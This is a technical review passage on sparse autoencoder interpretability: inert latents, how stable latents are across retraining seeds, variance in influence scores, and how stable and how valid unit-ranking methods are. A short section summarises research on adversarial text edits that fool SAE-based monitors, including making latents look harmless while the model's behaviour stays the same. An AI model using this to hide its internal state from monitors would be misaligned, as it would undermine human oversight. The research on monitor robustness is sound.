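Some SAE latents point in the same direction as a feature but never activate when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on this network and matched each feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and called the matching latent causally inert if it never activated.

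In a good SAE, which allowed four active latents at a time, two of the 22 matches were inert. Seventeen were inert in a deliberately poor SAE, which allowed 13 active latents. Only about a tenth of the features in the poor SAE passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between the two directions, so most of the 17 can't have passed it, although Bal describes them in the abstract as 77% of the features that did. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control over the computer's arithmetic, 18 features passed the test in the poor one, and three of those (17%) had inert latents. The good SAE again had two inert matches out of 22.

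The two inert matches in the good SAE arise because the toy network stored some pairs of features along the same line, pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE assigned one latent to each pair. Features 1 and 8 share a latent this way. Because a latent's activity can't be negative, it responds every time feature 1 appears and never when feature 8 does. Features 0 and 5 share another latent in the same way.

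For feature 8, this latent's measured influence depends on the intervention. Ablating the latent has no effect because its activity is already zero, and doubling its activity, Bocini's other intervention, would also do nothing. But when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which its encoder never produces, the output for feature 8 rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average.

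Bal didn't disturb the inputs, so the audit measures only influence. It does reveal a trap for anyone who measures both. A latent that is silent on the test inputs has zero influence, and its activity changes by zero unless the disturbance wakes it up. Suppose a share $q$ of the latents behave like this, and that the two scores are unrelated among the rest. The rank correlation between influence and absolute change across all latents is then

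$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}$$

With 9% silent latents, as in Bal's good SAE, this gives +0.25. The silent latents create this apparent trade-off entirely, and excluding latents that are inactive on the clean inputs removes it.

One latent in the poor SAE happened to be fragile. Bal counted 18 recovered features with three inert on one computer system, and 19 with four inert on another. The counts differed because one feature's match was so close to both cutoffs that rounding in the last digit decided how it was counted. This can happen in TopK designs because a tiny change can switch a latent near the cutoff on or off.

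Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even with a looser standard. One of the seven latents (14%) was inert, with a confidence interval from below 1% to 58%.

### Attacks on latents

Random rewording is milder than a deliberate attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines four scenarios in which an attacker edits the input text to manipulate an SAE's latents. It adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method first developed to find prompts that make language models produce harmful text.

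The earlier argument for a trade-off under attack doesn't carry over to these scenarios, because it assumed that the attacker wants to change the model's output. An attacker who targets the latents themselves has no reason to prefer those with large outgoing effects. One danger the paper describes is a prompt that makes the latents look harmless to a monitoring system. If the attacker also wants the model's behaviour to stay the same, the best latents to move are those with little influence. Attacks on latents could therefore move the least influential ones most, which would be the reverse of the trade-off.

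The scenarios concern how easily latents change, which is fragility. Testing the trade-off would also require an influence score for each latent that the attacks changed.

### Latents that reappear after retraining

The evidence about retraining is much better. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds and found that many latents had no counterpart in the other SAEs. The overlap falls as the number of latents grows. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an overlap of about 30% for large SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's study, compared with 93.3% for an SAE with only 15 latents. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific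 ones vary.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured both reappearance and influence in the same SAE. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called the latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained such a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

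To compare influence, they removed a random set of stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction of the layer, passed the result to the rest of GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They then did the same with four times as many unstable latents. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the predictions far more.

Stable latents are active more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, but this doesn't explain the result, because the unstable set had four times as many latents and was active about 1.6 times as often in total. Stable latents are also more likely to reach very high activity. The decoder directions all have length 1, so this difference isn't an artefact of scale. Stable latents could matter because they contribute more or because later layers respond to them more strongly, and the difference in activity doesn't settle which.

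This is the opposite of a trade-off, and it agrees with the earlier argument that the most important directions are the ones the data determine best. An SAE learns by reducing its reconstruction error, so every training run strongly favors the latents that reduce it most.

The result has three limits. It compares two extreme groups and leaves out the 38% of latents in between, so it gives no correlation, and a correlation over all latents could be weak. It does not cover disturbed inputs. Finally, the tool researchers used to describe GPT-2 changed across the 96 runs while GPT-2 itself stayed the same, so an unstable latent may describe something stable in the network.

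Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this last possibility. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the space they jointly covered was similar in every run. In a toy dataset, they placed 80 features in general position and another 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while each of the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. Any two different directions in a plane are enough to describe every point in it, so different runs can learn different directions. This resembles the earlier example of two units whose outgoing weights must add up to a fixed sum but can otherwise vary.

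The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. An older design, which penalises total activity instead of keeping a fixed number of latents active, had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the layer less accurately. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, so the stable latents in the trained model reflect something GPT-2 learned.

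### Does a latent's influence reappear with it?

Two latents can point in the same direction and still have different effects, because they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers. Li ablated a latent in one SAE, then separately ablated its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the two changes in the network's output. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

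$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change.

| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Matched pairs that pass | Pairs that pass with random decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 0 of 3,200 |
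| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 0 of 3,200 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 0 of 3,200 |

The share that passes varies widely, and a good match in direction isn't enough. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both their encoder weights and their decoder directions, but 208 of them failed. A formula for the mismatch at the edited layer itself shows why:

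$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activities across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. A pair with $r = 1$ and $c = 0.95$ but $\rho = 0.8$ has a mismatch of 0.48, far above the limit. Studies of reappearance usually count similar directions, so they can overstate how much of a latent's role survives retraining.

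For the same latents, Li measured the size of each ablation's effect and whether it carried over. The main results don't correlate the two, and a correlation would need careful interpretation because the error is divided by the size of the first effect. If the effects of two retrained latents typically differed by a fixed amount, more influential latents would have smaller relative errors and pass more often, even if their effects were no more stable.

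Between 8% and 58% of the sampled latents, depending on the setting, passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. In nine of the ten SAEs from the first two settings in the table, these latents reconstructed more of the layer's activity than any of 200 random sets of the same size. This again suggests, indirectly, that the latents that contribute most are the ones that reappear, though Li found that the advantage depended on the setting.

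### Small effects and backup carriers

Ablating one latent at a time may reveal very little. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports ablating 300 latents individually to measure each one's effect on a model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The average change was 0.0125 percentage points, while the paper's proposed method improved calibration by more than 15 points. Some latents helped and others hurt, so their effects partly cancel in the average, but the paper describes the individual effects as negligible too.

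*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, gives two reasons why ablation understates a latent's role. Several latents may carry the same information, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model may also recover the information from another token. The study therefore steers latents up and down instead of ablating them.

If most latents have almost no measurable influence, ranking them by influence largely reflects noise, so a study of single latents could miss a real relation between influence and stability, whether positive or negative.

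### Equal importance and unequal shares of activity

Researchers can also find features without an SAE, as directions identified by comparing activity with and without some property of the input. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists, and each feature determined one output.

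Lampinen and colleagues could nevertheless predict far more of the variance in the last layer before the output from the easy feature alone than from the hard feature alone. Features that appeared in only 10% of the lists also explained less of the variance than equally difficult features that appeared in half. When the experimenters taught a network the hard feature first, the gap between the easy and hard features narrowed but didn't close.

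They then pushed the layer's activity along each feature's direction until the network's answer flipped. The hard feature needed a much smaller push. We can see why with a feature that is present half the time and shifts the activity by a distance $d$ when present. Its variance is $d^2/4$, and if the decision boundary is halfway between the two positions, a push of $d/2$ flips the answer. A feature with a ninth of the variance has a third of the distance, so a third of the push is enough.

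Lampinen and colleagues suggest only that their result might have consequences for robustness, and they didn't test this. The same amount of noise would flip features with a small share more often, which might make them more fragile. But a disturbance to the input might move the two features by different amounts before it reached this layer.

If the conjecture is right, whether it counts as a trade-off depends on how influence is measured. Erasing either feature removes one of the network's two outputs, so by ablation the features are equally influential, and their difference in fragility is unrelated to influence. But a push of fixed size changes the output more for the hard feature, so by that measure it is both more influential and more fragile. The distance $d$ affects both influence and fragility here, much as a neuron's scale does.

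The pattern isn't universal. In one set of experiments with pictures of coloured, textured objects, the largest share in ordinary convolutional networks went to colour, the easiest feature, while in ResNets it went to shape, the hardest. So difficulty alone doesn't determine which features have small shares.

### Influence varies from input to input

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that a unit's influence is better treated as a random variable than as the fixed number this report has assumed so far, because it depends on the input and on what the experimenter replaces the unit's activity with. They calculated the exact effect of patching each connection between components of GPT-2 small, one input at a time, on standard tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name.

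For many connections, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the average effect. So a connection with an average effect of 10 would often have an effect of 5 or 15 on a particular sentence, even though all the sentences followed the same few templates.

Exact patching is slow, so researchers usually estimate effects from gradients. These estimates were much noisier, and their standard deviation often exceeded their average.

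Averaging over inputs helps. The typical error of an average over $n$ independent inputs, relative to its size, is

$$\frac{\text{SD}/\text{mean}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Reducing the error to 10% takes 25 inputs when the ratio is 0.5 and 225 when it is 1.5. A study can therefore reasonably correlate average influence with fragility, provided that it uses enough inputs and states which kind of input it averaged over. But the average doesn't measure how much a unit matters on any particular input.

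Small errors in the averages can still change which components look important. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same dataset and used gradient estimates to select the connections responsible for a task. The selected sets had an average overlap of 0.56, so two sets of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. When they reworded the prompts instead, the overlap was about 0.80. Changing the method's settings could lower the overlap much further, in one case to 0.09 when compared with a typical result.

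As with activity, absolute and relative measures can lead to different conclusions. If the standard deviation of each connection's influence is about half its average, the most influential connections have the least stable influence in absolute terms, but all connections are about equally stable relative to their average.

When experimenters create the replacement value by adding noise to the input, as Méloux and colleagues did in another test, a unit's patching effect also depends partly on its fragility to noise. Correlating the two would then partly compare fragility with itself. Zero ablation doesn't have this particular problem.

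### Stable rankings that pick the wrong units

Influence scores vary with the sample of inputs. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring methods that give the same ranking every time are better at finding the units that matter. The units were the rows of a language model's weight matrices, each of which produces one number in a layer's output.

They ranked units by estimated importance using several methods, called selectors. Wanda multiplies the size of a row's weights by the typical size of its inputs. Mean activation uses the average size of the row's output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit for the output backwards through the network. The consensus selector combines the rankings from integrated gradients and LRP.

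For each method, Eswar and colleagues measured rank stability as the rank correlation between scores calculated from eight text samples and from 128. To measure validity, they set the lowest-scoring 30% of rows to zero and recorded the model's perplexity, then did the same with the highest-scoring 30%. The validity gap is the second perplexity minus the first. A good method should give a large gap, because removing important rows should raise perplexity much more than removing unimportant ones. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

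| Method | Rank stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% | Validity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million |

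From top to bottom, rank stability falls and the validity gap rises at every step, so the rank correlation between them is −1. Only two of the 120 possible orders of five methods, the identical order and the reversed one, give a perfect correlation, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017.

That p-value is too low, because the consensus is built from two of the other methods. Without it, four methods remain and the p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. The gap is also a crude measure, because a model with a perplexity of 1.4 million is already completely broken, so LRP's much larger figure means little. It is more informative to judge the methods only by how little damage results from removing the rows they rate unimportant. The consensus then comes first and LRP third, and the rank correlation between stability and validity is −0.70 (p = 0.23).

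A very stable ranking can be very wrong. Wanda's ranking hardly changes with the text, yet removing the rows it scores lowest destroys the model. The ranking is probably stable because Wanda's scores depend mostly on the weights, which are the same for any text. A ranking by weight size alone would be perfectly stable, since it uses no text. Real influence varies with the input, so a ranking that tracks it should shift somewhat when it is based on only eight samples. Eswar and colleagues report the same mismatch between stability and validity in another model, Qwen3-8B.

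Each line in the table describes a scoring method, not a unit, so the table does not show a trade-off between influence and stability in units. It reports how stable each method's ranking is and how valid it is, meaning how well it predicts damage. Within any of these rankings, the influential rows could be more stable than the rest, less stable or no different, without changing any of the table's five lines. The audit therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that influential units are fragile.
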